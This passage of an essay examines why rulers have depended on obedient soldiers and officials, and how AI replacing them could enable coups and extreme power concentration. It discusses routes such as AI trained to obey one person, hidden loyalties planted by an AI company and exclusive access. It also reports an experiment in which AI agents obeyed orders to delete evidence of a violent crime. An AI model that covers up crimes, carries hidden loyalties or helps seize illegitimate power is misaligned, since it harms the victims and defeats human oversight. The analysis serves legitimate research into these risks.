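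Harari's *Nexus* (2024) repeats that AI could tilt the balance towards totalitarian rule, but adds that dictators should fear it. A government can't frighten a chatbot with prison, and a chatbot that has learned from the country's constitution may point out that the police are breaking it. An AI system that sought power would also gain it more easily in a dictatorship, where it would have to manipulate only one suspicious man. Harari now puts more weight on whether a society can discover and correct its own mistakes, which brings him closer to his critics, but he has not withdrawn the claim that AI can process the information that overwhelmed Stalin's officials.

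### Which limits would remain

AI would help most with overload. If AI agents could have settled the routine cases, Stalin would not have had to choose the legal article for a trolleybus manager. He could also have delegated to agents instead of subordinates, who would then have had less chance to build independent power in the middle of the hierarchy. This assumes that the agents are well aligned with him, because they would have to apply his wishes to cases he had not foreseen.

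AI would also reduce the need to trust officials about physical facts. Software can estimate crops from satellite images without relying on reports from people who may lie because they fear arrest. Luis Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared countries' official growth figures with satellite records of light at night and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about a third. A ruler could use the same method to check his own provinces. Officials would still try to cheat, for instance by leaving lights on in empty buildings, but deceiving several independent instruments is harder than writing a false telegram.

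People can disguise their opinions and intentions once they know that someone is measuring them. AI may detect some hidden discontent from purchases, travel or private conversations, until people learn from arrests to hide those signs too. More computing power does not remove this limit, but a ruler could learn more about his subjects' opinions by punishing fewer people for expressing them.

The ruler's own reactions are the hardest problem to solve with automation. Stalin could have had a perfect estimate of the 1932 harvest and still refused to admit a famine. An AI adviser would not fear for its life, so it could in principle tell him what Golikov would not. But he could retrain or replace an adviser whose answers annoyed him, and after a few rounds he would have one that agreed with him. A mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues, summarised by CyberPeace (2026), suggests that constant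 agreement from a chatbot can lead even a perfectly rational user into a false belief. A dictator who selects his own chatbot is likely to be more vulnerable to this.

Errors of this kind do not necessarily bring a regime down. The famine killed millions of people, and the Red Army suffered enormous losses because it was surprised in June 1941, but Stalin died in office. The police could carry out Order 00447 without accurate information about who opposed him, because they had a quota to fill and could fill it with innocent people whose names they had on cards.

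## Why rulers have needed soldiers and clerks to obey

The policemen who filled Stalin's quotas and the clerks who pulled the cards could have refused, but hardly any did. The oldest reply to the fear of total power is that such people might refuse. A ruler depends on others to carry out his orders, and he is powerless if enough of them stop. Telegraphs and railways did not change this, because an order that arrived within minutes still needed somebody to carry it out.

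### Three versions of the argument

The classic statement of rulers' dependence on obedience is Étienne de La Boétie's *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, which he wrote as a student around 1550. According to Liberty Fund's *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, it was too radical to appear in his lifetime. La Boétie wondered why whole nations suffer plunder and cruelty "not from an army, not from a barbarian horde", but from one man. A tyrant has only two eyes and two hands of his own, and he relies on his subjects to spy and strike for him. Donoso Cortés later counted a king's million eyes and million arms as his strength, but in La Boétie's view each of them belonged to a person who could stop serving. If enough people stopped, the tyrant would fall without being attacked, like a statue without its base.

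La Boétie gave two main reasons why people keep serving. One is habit, since the first generation yields to force but "those who come after them obey without regret". The other is profit. Five or six favourites share the tyrant's gains, six hundred people profit under them, and six thousand under those. The second reason weakens his advice to stop serving, because a subject who does so faces thousands of people who want him to continue.

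Two centuries later David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, narrowed the group whose consent a ruler needs. He argued that every government rests on opinion, because "Force is always on the side of the governed". A Roman emperor could drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". They had to believe that he had a right to rule, or at least that his government was as good as any they could easily get. Fear alone could not be enough, because one man can overpower only a few people by himself. Any power beyond that depends on what people think and on what they presume others think.

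What soldiers presume about one another explains how an army can obey a ruler whom most of them dislike. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the logic in 1978, using riots as his example. Suppose that in a garrison of a hundred soldiers, one will refuse an order by himself, a second will refuse once one man has, a third once two have, and so on. The first refusal then sets off all the others. In another garrison, the only difference is that the second soldier waits until two men have refused, so the first remains alone and the officers arrest him. The soldiers in the two garrisons hold almost the same opinions, and neither they nor the ruler can tell in advance which garrison will mutiny.

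In 1893 Tolstoy applied the argument to conscription. An emperor could buy the loyalty of a small guard, but competition between states had forced Europe's governments to draft nearly every man. Each recruit became "a prop of the government organization", whom his officers might order to shoot peasants for refusing to leave their land. Tolstoy called universal service the keystone of the state and expected the state to fall with it. He thought governments knew the danger. The German chancellor, Leo von Caprivi, had told parliament that he needed better pay for non-commissioned officers to have reliable men against socialism. The Russian army posted recruits from the borderlands to the centre and those from the centre to the borderlands, which made them less likely to have to shoot their neighbours.

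Tolstoy also calculated that a man lost less by refusing to serve than by serving. A Russian who refused usually risked two or three years of prison or exile, while one who served gave up as many as five years and might have to kill or die. Yet few men refused, which Tolstoy attributed to a kind of hypnosis. In 1914 millions of conscripts reported for duty across Europe. For a time, conscription gave governments far more soldiers without noticeably reducing obedience.

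### Petrograd, Leipzig and Moscow

Russia's conscripts stopped obeying in March 1917. The tsar had some 160,000 soldiers in Petrograd when crowds began demonstrating for bread on 8 March, by the Western calendar. Two days later he telegraphed an order to end the unrest by the next day, and at first the troops obeyed. On 11 March a training detachment of the Volynsky Regiment shot dead about forty people on one of the city's main squares.

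That night Timofei Kirpichnikov, a sergeant in the detachment, agreed with other non-commissioned officers not to fire again. In the morning their men refused to march out, and somebody shot their captain. They now faced execution for mutiny unless others joined them, so they ran to the neighbouring barracks to bring out other regiments. By evening more than 60,000 soldiers had joined them.

Most of the garrison belonged to reserve battalions, which had few experienced officers and were full of new conscripts and recovering wounded who dreaded the front. The Semyonovsky Guards, who had crushed the Moscow rising of 1905, had lost many of their trained men in the war, and their reserve battalion in the capital joined the mutiny. So the war had weakened the tsar's hold on his capital well before the railwaymen delayed his train.

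In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the refusal came before anyone had ordered the troops to shoot. Erich Honecker, East Germany's leader, had told the districts to stop any further disturbances at the outset. About 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen stood ready in the city, though some militiamen had stayed away. The conductor Kurt Masur, three local party secretaries and two other citizens appealed for calm over loudspeakers. When far more people marched than the authorities had expected, the acting district party chief, Helmut Hackenberg, called Berlin for instructions. Egon Krenz, a senior member of the leadership, promised to call back. Before he did, Hackenberg and the police chief ordered their forces to hold back and only defend themselves.

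Hackenberg, who was not a rebel, used his direct line to the capital, but neither he nor anyone there wanted to take responsibility for a massacre. Soviet troops in East Germany had crushed an uprising in 1953, but this time they were staying in their barracks.

On 18 August 1991 senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home, and the next day they sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, resisted them from its parliament building, with tens of thousands of people outside. The plotters planned for Alpha, the KGB's elite commando group, to lead an assault on the building in the early hours of 21 August. Alpha's officers discussed the plan and declined to take part. They expected to kill hundreds of civilians, and they remembered Vilnius in January, where fourteen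 civilians had died in an operation that Gorbachev then denied ordering. Several generals also worked against the assault, though some may have exaggerated their part afterwards. The defence minister withdrew the troops on 21 August.

In *Durable, Fickle, or Irrelevant?*, Katz (2026) revisits his earlier comparison of six attempted revolutions, including this one. In the successful cases, a few key officers had kept the army from crushing the opposition by refusing to obey, while popular movements without such help had failed. He thought most of them had wanted to keep the army from fighting itself, rather than having become democrats. Leipzig fits less well, because the army had not split there. In all three cities, however, the people who refused had reason to think others would refuse too, or that their superiors would abandon them if they obeyed.

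Rulers need civilians to obey them as well as soldiers. In March 1920 a brigade of German troops occupied Berlin and installed an official named Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The army would not fire on the brigade, so Kapp controlled the capital. But senior civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money without an authorised signature, and a general strike shut off transport and power. He gave up after four days.

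### How Beijing secured obedience

China's leaders overcame a refusal of this kind in 1989. After weeks of student protests, they declared martial law in Beijing on 20 May. Crowds blocked the first columns of troops and argued with the soldiers, who withdrew. General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army near the capital, had already told his superiors that he would not lead it into the city. A military court later sentenced him to five years in prison.

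The government replaced Xu and kept the troops in camps outside Beijing for about ten days, where political officers drilled them in the party's view that they faced a counter-revolutionary riot. It also brought in perhaps 200,000 men from many different armies, so a unit that mutinied would have had to deal with several others it did not know. On the night of 3 June the troops advanced with live ammunition. They killed at least several hundred people, possibly thousands, and the 38th Army did much of the shooting. The army's political chief reportedly counted 111 officers who had seriously breached discipline and 1,400 soldiers who had thrown away their weapons and fled.

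In Granovetter's terms, the government kept the first refusal from leading to a second. It had two weeks and many armies to choose from, whereas the tsar had to rely on the troops already in his capital. Deng Xiaoping, who made the final decision, also had unusual standing with the generals because he had served as a political commissar in the civil war that brought the party to power. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded in rebellion last because leaders and commanders who fought together can trust each other to share power. The Soviet Union also began in armed revolution, but its founders were long dead by 1991.

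### How often mass campaigns succeed

Judging how often refusal works requires data on many cases. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected data on campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence, and argued in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) that unarmed campaigns succeed more often than armed ones. In their account, unarmed campaigns attract more people from more parts of society, including relatives and neighbours of the security forces, and so persuade more of the regime's supporters to defect. Chenoweth's 2020 update, *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, covers 628 campaigns that began between 1900 and 2019, of which 565 had ended. A campaign counts as successful if it reaches its goal within a year of its peak.

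| Outcome | Mostly nonviolent campaigns | Armed campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success, 1900–2019 | 16% | 12% |
| Failure, 1900–2019 | 33% | 61% |
| Success, since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

People may choose peaceful methods where soldiers already seem reluctant to shoot, and take up arms elsewhere. Chenoweth reports that the advantage of peaceful campaigns remains after accounting for the type of regime, its repression and its military strength. But nobody can measure beforehand how willing soldiers are to fire, so part of the advantage may still come from this choice.

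The success rate of nonviolent campaigns reached 65% in the 1990s, then declined. Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements. Average participation at a campaign's peak fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% since 2010. More campaigns now have a violent fringe, and social media lets organisers draw a crowd before they have built an organisation that can negotiate or keep up a strike. Maksimovic and Raqib (2026), in *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?*, agree that movements have mistaken visibility for leverage, but add that regimes have modernised their repression.

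These two explanations are hard to separate. If the police arrest organisers early, as China's surveillance systems help them do, fewer people will march and the data will record a smaller movement. A campaign that never starts is not recorded at all. Cebul (2025), in *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion*, finds that elected leaders with authoritarian aims are copying such pre-emptive methods from autocrats. The true decline may therefore be worse than the figures suggest. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that mass movements demanding democracy have lost in about 90% of cases since 2010. This figure is bleaker than Chenoweth's, but the two are not comparable because Chenoweth's also includes campaigns for independence or a change of leader.

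Some soldiers or police usually shoot, even when a campaign succeeds. Peace Science Digest, summarising another study by Chenoweth, reports that 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 suffered some lethal violence, up from 80% between 1900 and 2006. Mass killings were much rarer, occurring in 23% of nonviolent campaigns between 1955 and 2013, compared with 68% of violent ones. A ruler can usually find somebody to fire into a crowd, but it is harder to find enough people who will keep doing it.

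Refusal also takes several forms. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates find in *Disaggregating Defection* (2026) that nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while desertion and changing sides are more common in violent campaigns. Hackenberg's men in Leipzig held back without joining the marchers. South Korean soldiers also held back in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops into parliament. The special forces commander later testified that he had not passed on an order to drag out the members, who voted the decree down within hours.

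Deserting is harder, because a soldier needs somewhere to go. *Soldier Defections in Myanmar* draws on accounts from men who left the army after its 2021 coup. They left out of disgust at violence against civilians, but most relied on help from the resistance. Thousands of soldiers and police deserted, yet the army kept fighting.

### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. In a simple illustration, the ruler's yearly risk of losing power is

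*P* = *a*/*s* + *bs*

where *s* is the army's strength, *a*/*s* is the risk of a successful revolt and *bs* is the risk of a coup. The total is lowest when *s* = √(*a*/*b*). If *a* is 4% and *b* is 1%, the best strength is 2 and the total risk is 4%. If the rebels become four times as dangerous, the ruler should double his army, but his total risk also doubles, to 8%.

McMahon and Slantchev object in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015) that a general who seizes power must then defeat the state's enemies himself, so a serious threat makes a coup less attractive. If *b* falls to 0.25% as the rebels grow stronger, the ruler can have an army of strength 8, and his total risk returns to 4%. If his soldiers were machines that could not turn on him, *b* would be zero and only money would limit the size of his force.

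But an army can also bring down a ruler by doing nothing. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that this is the main reason dictators fear competent armies. Such armies often survive a change of regime, so their officers have little reason to save the old ruler unless the rebels threaten the whole elite. The Moscow coup fits this argument well. Air force commander Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who opposed the coup, became Soviet defence minister within days, and Pavel Grachev, the paratroop commander who worked with Yeltsin, became Russia's defence minister the next year.

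Rulers try to protect themselves by splitting their forces into rival units, promoting relatives and spying on officers, but these measures can backfire. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, finds that security forces are more likely to defect during an uprising if the ruler has used a broad range of them. The measures may breed resentment, though rulers who already distrust their armies are also more likely to use them. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* summarises a study by Christoph Dworschak, who argues that the purpose of the split matters because units created to watch one another judge an uprising's chances differently from units created for specialised work, and soldiers tend to join the side they expect to win.

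Soldiers who abandon one despot may also install another. Katz reports a 2026 study by Sean Paul Ashley of nonviolent revolutions between 1945 and 2013. Coups and civil wars were more likely after revolutions in which security forces had defected, and the new regimes were less democratic. In Egypt the army let President Hosni Mubarak fall in 2011 and overthrew his elected successor two years later. In Madagascar, during the wave of youth protests that *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* describes, an army unit refused to fire on protesters in October 2025 and joined them. Within a week its colonel was president. The same unit had helped bring the previous president to power in 2009.

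### Orwell on cheap and costly weapons

Hume's claim that force is always on the side of the governed assumes that numbers decide a fight. George Orwell, in *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, argued that whether they do depends on the weapon. Despotism tends to prevail when the dominant weapon is costly or hard to make, but "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers inherently tyrannical, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades inherently democratic. He thought the American and French revolutions were possible because almost any country could make a flintlock musket, and that every advance since the rifle had favoured the state. He expected the atomic bomb to complete the process by leaving two or three super-states that nobody could conquer or overthrow.

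The history of the musket gives Orwell's rule mixed support. The defeat of the Decembrists in 1825 fits it, since they had the same muskets as the loyal troops and Nicholas I beat them with cannon, a costlier weapon. But Russia remained an autocracy throughout the age of the musket, and most of Europe was autocratic for much of it. Cheap firearms gave ordinary people a chance mainly where they were organised, or where a government needed so many of them as soldiers that it had to bargain for their loyalty. In the second case, Orwell's argument is close to Tolstoy's, because the ruler depends on soldiers' willingness to obey.

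Tanks helped China's rulers crush the protests in Beijing, but in Moscow a major of the Taman Division turned his tanks round to defend Yeltsin's parliament. A tank needs a crew of three or four, and however expensive it is, it is no use to a ruler if the crew will not obey. Costly weapons may favour despots partly because they put firepower in fewer hands, so the ruler has fewer people to pay and watch.

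Revolts still succeeded against states with atomic bombs, though Orwell had feared the bomb would make revolt impossible. France tested one in 1960 and still had to leave Algeria in 1962. The Soviet Union collapsed with roughly 30,000 warheads, which were useless against a crowd in its own capital. Orwell was closer to the truth in expecting the bomb to prevent war between the great powers but leave a "peace that is no peace".

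Small drones look like the cheap weapon Orwell hoped for. In Ukraine, pilots have destroyed tanks worth millions of dollars with drones that cost a few hundred and that volunteers can assemble from commercial parts. Resistance groups in Myanmar dropped bombs from converted farm and hobby drones and helped drive the army from many of its bases in 2023 and 2024. But Orwell excluded weapons that the other side learns to counter. Myanmar's army bought its own drones and jamming equipment, largely from China, and retook some of the ground it had lost.

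A single drone is cheap, but Russia and Ukraine each use millions of them. A war on that scale favours the side with factories and a secure supply of motors, batteries and chips, many of which come from China. Rebels can more easily use drones to surprise a government than to outlast it. A government that uses drones against its own people still depends on pilots, who may refuse, unless software flies the drones.

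## What changes if AI does the work of soldiers and officials

Advanced AI could make a ruler's soldiers and officials unnecessary, whereas earlier inventions made them more effective. If software flew the drones, for example, there would be no pilots to refuse orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces. It argues that AI could increase what a state can do while reducing its need for people.

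In *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the researcher Rose Hadshar argues that large projects have required many workers, whom organisers have to convince that the project is at least acceptable. Her examples are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which employs 1.5 million. The Manhattan Project is a weak example, because most of its workers did not know they were building a bomb and so could not refuse on that ground.

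### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose an unlawful act, such as arresting a parliament, needs 50 people, and each of them has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 comply is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. If the act needs only five people, the chance is about 77%. If copies of a single AI model fill all 50 posts and decide alike, there is in effect only one decision. All the copies comply 95% of the time, and all refuse the other 5%.

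People do not decide independently either, because they have heard the same speeches, fear the same punishments and watch one another. *The Law of Constitutional Capture*, an article on how elected leaders take over a legal system, describes law as a system of predictions, in which officials follow a rule because they expect other officials to follow it. Once they expect others to obey a ruler's unlawful order, they have the same reason to obey it themselves.

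In a hypothetical case, the order looks routine nine times in ten, and each person then has a 1% chance of refusing. It looks so outrageous one time in ten that each has a 41% chance of refusing. The average chance of refusal is still 5%, but the chance that all 50 comply rises to 54%.

| Who fills the 50 posts | Chance that all comply |
|---|---|
| 50 people who decide independently | 8% |
| 50 people who react to the same circumstances | 54% |
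| 5 independent people and 45 copies of one AI model | 74% |
| 50 copies of one AI model | 95% |

A ruler therefore gets most of the benefit before he has replaced everybody. But the calculation assumes that a single refusal stops the act. If he can manage without any five of the 50 people, he has a 96% chance of success even if they all decide independently, and AI adds almost nothing. Replacing people helps him most when each is hard to do without, as the special forces commander was in Seoul in 2024, or when someone who refuses could warn the victims.

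### Whether copies decide alike

Some evidence comes from *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026), an experiment with 16 language models. Each model played an agent that monitored employees' messages at a fictional company and had instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. An employee who had discovered fraud went to meet the chief executive in the basement and then wrote to a colleague that he was trapped and bleeding. The chief executive told the agent that he had dealt with the employee permanently and ordered it to delete the employee's messages.

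Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each model in January 2026. Seven models deleted the evidence every time, four never did, and five sometimes did. Altogether the agents obeyed in 105 of 160 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the man in all ten of its runs. So the outcome depended much more on which model the company used than on which copy of that model was running.

Ten runs are too few to prove that a model always obeys, since one that obeys 95% of the time has about a 60% chance of obeying in all ten. The models may also have recognised the story as a test. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined several models. The researchers gave a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, each of 876 harmful requests under 20 settings that varied the randomness of its answers. Its decision whether to comply changed at least once for 32% of the requests. Copies of a model are therefore less uniform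 than the simple calculation assumes.

This variation does not protect people as human disagreement does, because a ruler can start a new copy whenever one refuses. If each copy refuses 95% of the time, independently of the others, he has a 90% chance of finding one that complies within 45 attempts. He can delete the copies that refuse, while a soldier who refuses may tell his friends or the newspapers. He can also rehearse a coup in a simulation and retrain the copies until they take part, whereas an officer who rehearsed one with his regiment would risk arrest.

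Developers could also train models to refuse. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, written by Askell, Carlsmith and others and published in January 2026, sets out the values the company wants them to have. As Belshaw paraphrases it, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful demonstrators. A model that reliably refused in all 50 posts would be a greater obstacle to a coup than any human garrison. But whoever controls a model's training can train it to stop refusing, and a ruler could divide the work so that no copy saw enough of the plan to object.

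An AI that respects the law can still serve a despot, because he makes the law. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested whether models would help people get around rules that had lost their moral authority. In one case, a volunteer who left water in the desert for refugees asked how to disable the tracking device on his truck, because a new law made his work a crime. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini Thinking refused to help. A human border guard charged with enforcing the same law might have let the truck pass.

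### Three routes to a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI more capable than people could let a tiny group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three routes, which differ in who controls the AI and how openly they control it.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems openly trained to obey him personally instead of the law. If he later cancelled an election, he wouldn't need help from anyone who could refuse. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar suggested that he might get away with this because AI would also be replacing the officials who might have objected.

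The weakness of this route is that legislators, judges and generals would see a leader acquiring a private army while they still had the power to stop him. But they would have to refuse the machines years before the coup, when they were approving a budget and the purchase looked like a way to save money. This route is easiest for someone who is already a despot, because no court or parliament can stop him.

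**Hidden loyalty.** The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems serve him while they appear to serve their buyers. If governments and armies came to depend on those systems, he could use them to take control. The systems could also pass the loyalty on to their successors if the company used them to build those successors.

Nobody has publicly documented such a plot. At first it would need skilled engineers inside the company, any of whom could refuse to help or report it. The systems would also have to pass the buyers' tests, and a government that bought from several companies would be harder to capture. The danger grows as AI takes over the development work, because fewer people have to know about the plot.

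**Exclusive access.** Executives or officials keep for themselves AI systems that are far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons, and use them to build up power until they can take over. The most discussed way to get so far ahead is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster.

80,000 Hours concedes that an intelligence explosion may never happen, or may end early enough for rivals to catch up. The plotters would also need armed force, whether by hacking military systems, building their own or persuading soldiers to join them. They might not need much, since a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. But a parliament that still had human soldiers and a comparable AI system could resist them.

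The researchers also posted *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter objected to all three routes. The commenter argued that a person who seizes power with AI has to trust it and can't easily use people to control it, which makes it easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself. This might deter a cautious person, but the men who tried to seize Moscow in 1991 were not cautious, since they had not made sure that their own commandos would obey them. If researchers solve alignment, even a cautious plotter will have less to fear from AI.

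### Losing influence without a coup

A government could also stop depending on its people without anybody planning it, as AI takes over their work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence the state by voting, protesting and petitioning, but also because the state needs their work. This second source of influence is easy to overlook because every state so far has needed its people's work.

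- **Taxes.** If AI systems produce most of the country's income, the government loses a reason to keep its citizens skilled and productive.
- **Soldiers and police.** A government cannot badly mistreat the people from whom it recruits its forces, because those forces may overthrow it or let others do so.
- **Officials and judges.** People apply laws with some discretion, whereas a legal system that AI drafts and interprets could become too complicated for citizens to use.

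A government has ordinary reasons to replace people in all three roles. AI can work at night, costs less and, if its controls hold, does not take bribes or build an independent following. A state that kept people in these roles would fear falling behind its rivals. The results might look excellent, with less crime, less petty corruption and better services. Elections could continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law meant.

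In the more extreme version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, politicians lose control as well, and the technology in effect runs the country without a ruler. Herzen, by contrast, imagined a khan who used the new tools for his own purposes.

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such accounts leave out politics. He says they contain many feedback loops that make the danger worse and none that slow it down. They also depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. He expects the anticipation of powerful AI to cause upheaval, perhaps before the technology does, and he thinks the path could branch or reverse.

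This is a good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and reply that companies enriched by AI would use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. But they do not show that this influence would always overcome opposition. Opposition could also speed up the process, because a government whose clerks strike against automation has a new reason to automate their jobs. Protesters would have their best chance early, while the state still needed their labour, but few of them may have lost anything at that stage.

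*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of proposed catastrophes, adds that concentrated power is not in itself permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment also has to explain why the ways of correcting concentrated power would fail. Kulveit and colleagues offer such an explanation for the leverage people had as taxpayers and soldiers, which depended on their usefulness to the state. The explanation is less convincing for elections and courts, which can bind a government that does not need its voters economically, as long as someone still enforces election results and court rulings.

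### What resource states suggest

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, focus more on money. They compare a country run on AI with a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its people. Many such states neglect their citizens because schooling them brings the rulers little revenue. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies to have the same incentive to neglect people once AI does most of the work, and they call this the intelligence curse.

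They give two reasons why powerful people look after everyone else: the others bring in money, and they can affect who stays in power. For a selfish ruler, this means that spending on a citizen's health and schooling is worthwhile if

*tg* + *r* > *c*

Here *c* is the cost, *g* is the increase in the citizen's lifetime earnings, *t* is the share the ruler takes in tax, and *r* is the value to him of the votes he wins or the unrest he avoids. Suppose the spending costs $50,000 and raises earnings by $200,000, of which he takes 30%. He gets back $60,000, so he spends the money even if he has nothing to fear from the citizen. If competition from AI cuts the increase in earnings to $50,000, he gets back only $15,000. He will spend the money only if the citizen's vote or good behaviour is worth more than $35,000 to him.

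The Intelligence Curse draws on work by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog to discuss two oil states, which show how much depends on *r*. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept most of the money.

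Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south, so he had good reason to buy his subjects' loyalty. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can withdraw such concessions when the threat passes. They also expect AI surveillance and autonomous drones to make revolt much less threatening, which would reduce *r* at the same time as AI reduces *g*.

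Norwegians also benefited from oil, but through elections. Norway was a stable democracy with capable officials before it found oil, and its national fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but strong democracies did not. On this evidence, a democracy that automates its economy has a fair chance of remaining a democracy, while a despotism that does so would probably treat its people worse.

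Some of the other evidence is weaker. Drago and Laine point to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where most people are very poor although the country has minerals worth $24 trillion. But those minerals are still in the ground, so they don't yet provide rulers with income. Political scientists also dispute whether the resource curse exists. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over many decades and found in 2011 that oil did not generally make them more autocratic. But Michael Ross argues that oil has harmed democracy since the 1970s, when governments took over the industry from foreign companies.

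AI could make the resource curse stronger than oil does. Oil states still need people to run their ministries and serve in their armies, and they know the oil may run out. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) fears that capable AI and robots would end the dependence between rich and poor that has existed throughout history. He observes that industrial countries built welfare states partly to prevent socialist revolutions, and he thinks future elites would have little reason to pay for a universal basic income. He considers this catastrophic outcome unlikely, but says total output could shrink if it happened, because there would be fewer people left to provide for.

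AI could also weaken the curse by making people cheaper to look after. If AI teachers and doctors cut the cost in the example from $50,000 to $5,000, the ruler's $15,000 in tax would more than cover it. A despot might then keep his subjects healthy and comfortable for very little money, much like the guardian Tocqueville imagined. People would be better off than in Equatorial Guinea, but their comfort would depend on his continued goodwill.

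### How much concentration counts as extreme

These routes lead to different results, so researchers have tried to define the outcome they fear. 80,000 Hours describes it as a world in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) sets three conditions. AI must enable a person or small group to acquire power, they must use that power to severely disempower most people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

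Both definitions are about the whole world. A colonel who used AI to seize a small country would not meet either of them unless his power spread, although the people he ruled might notice little difference. The definitions help separate claims that need different evidence. Whether AI could help the colonel depends on whether it can replace his soldiers. Anyone who claims that AI could give a few people control of the world also has to explain why other countries would fail to stop them.

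Stead and Hobbs also describe ways power could become entrenched. In two of them, rulers come to depend less on people who can refuse them. Heads of state have always relied on a coalition of generals, spies and senior officials who could remove them, and loyal AI could take over the coalition's work. Ordinary people have had influence through their labour, spending and military service, and automation could make all three less valuable. The coalition matters more to a despot's day-to-day survival because it includes the people with guns and access to his office. He has to keep rewarding them or they will look for another leader, whereas software needs electricity and maintenance but no share of the profits.

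Hadshar's profile groups the causes differently, into power grabs, economic forces and interference with people's ability to understand what is happening, and she expects them to work together. In her invented scenario, an American company called Apex AI gains political power without violence. It wins seats on a government council that controls AI development, and by 2032 AI companies pay most of the country's federal taxes. When the president proposes blocking a merger that would benefit Apex, the council's AI systems forecast economic collapse, and he gives up. Citizens who ask their own AI assistants about the merger hear that it is in the national interest.

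The scenario shows how the causes could combine, but it is plausible only if each one is strong. It also assumes that nearly all advice comes from a few related systems, so nobody can get a good second opinion. In the profile, Hadshar allows that competition might keep power distributed, and that the people who hold power today, including voters, will try hard to keep it.

### What AI can do in late 2026

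Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI never advanced beyond its present level, she would worry about moderate concentration of power but not much about the extreme kind. The argument therefore depends on how much of a state's work AI can take over and how soon. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gives little guidance, because two nearly identical questions produced very different forecasts. The researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do all human tasks by 2047, but the same chance that it would be able to replace all human occupations only by 2116.

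AI has advanced furthest in software work. In March 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that the best model had a 50% chance of completing a task that took a skilled person about an hour, and that this length had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, it would reach eight hours by December 2026. The strongest agents now often finish tasks that long or longer. A government could use such agents to build and maintain the databases and filters that its police and censors need, with far fewer programmers who might object.

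AI is also close to being able to do much office work. In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test based on tasks from 44 occupations, including compliance officers, social workers and supervisors of police detectives. Experts judged the best model's work as good as or better than a professional's in just under half of the tasks. By December 2025 OpenAI reported a figure of about 71% for GPT-5.2. The tasks were self-contained and had clear instructions. Much of a ministry's work is like this, but negotiating with a governor who is hiding something is not. Rivasseau's agents read employees' messages and deleted evidence, which is the sort of clerical work a police state depends on.

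Armies use AI mostly for desk work and to support human operators. In December 2025 the US Department of War launched GenAI.mil, which offered Google's Gemini model to about three million military and civilian staff. Some Ukrainian drones can steer themselves through the last part of an attack after a pilot has chosen the target, so jamming the radio link no longer stops them. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with only drones and ground robots, so no infantry had to advance. People still operated the machines remotely, and any of them could have refused.

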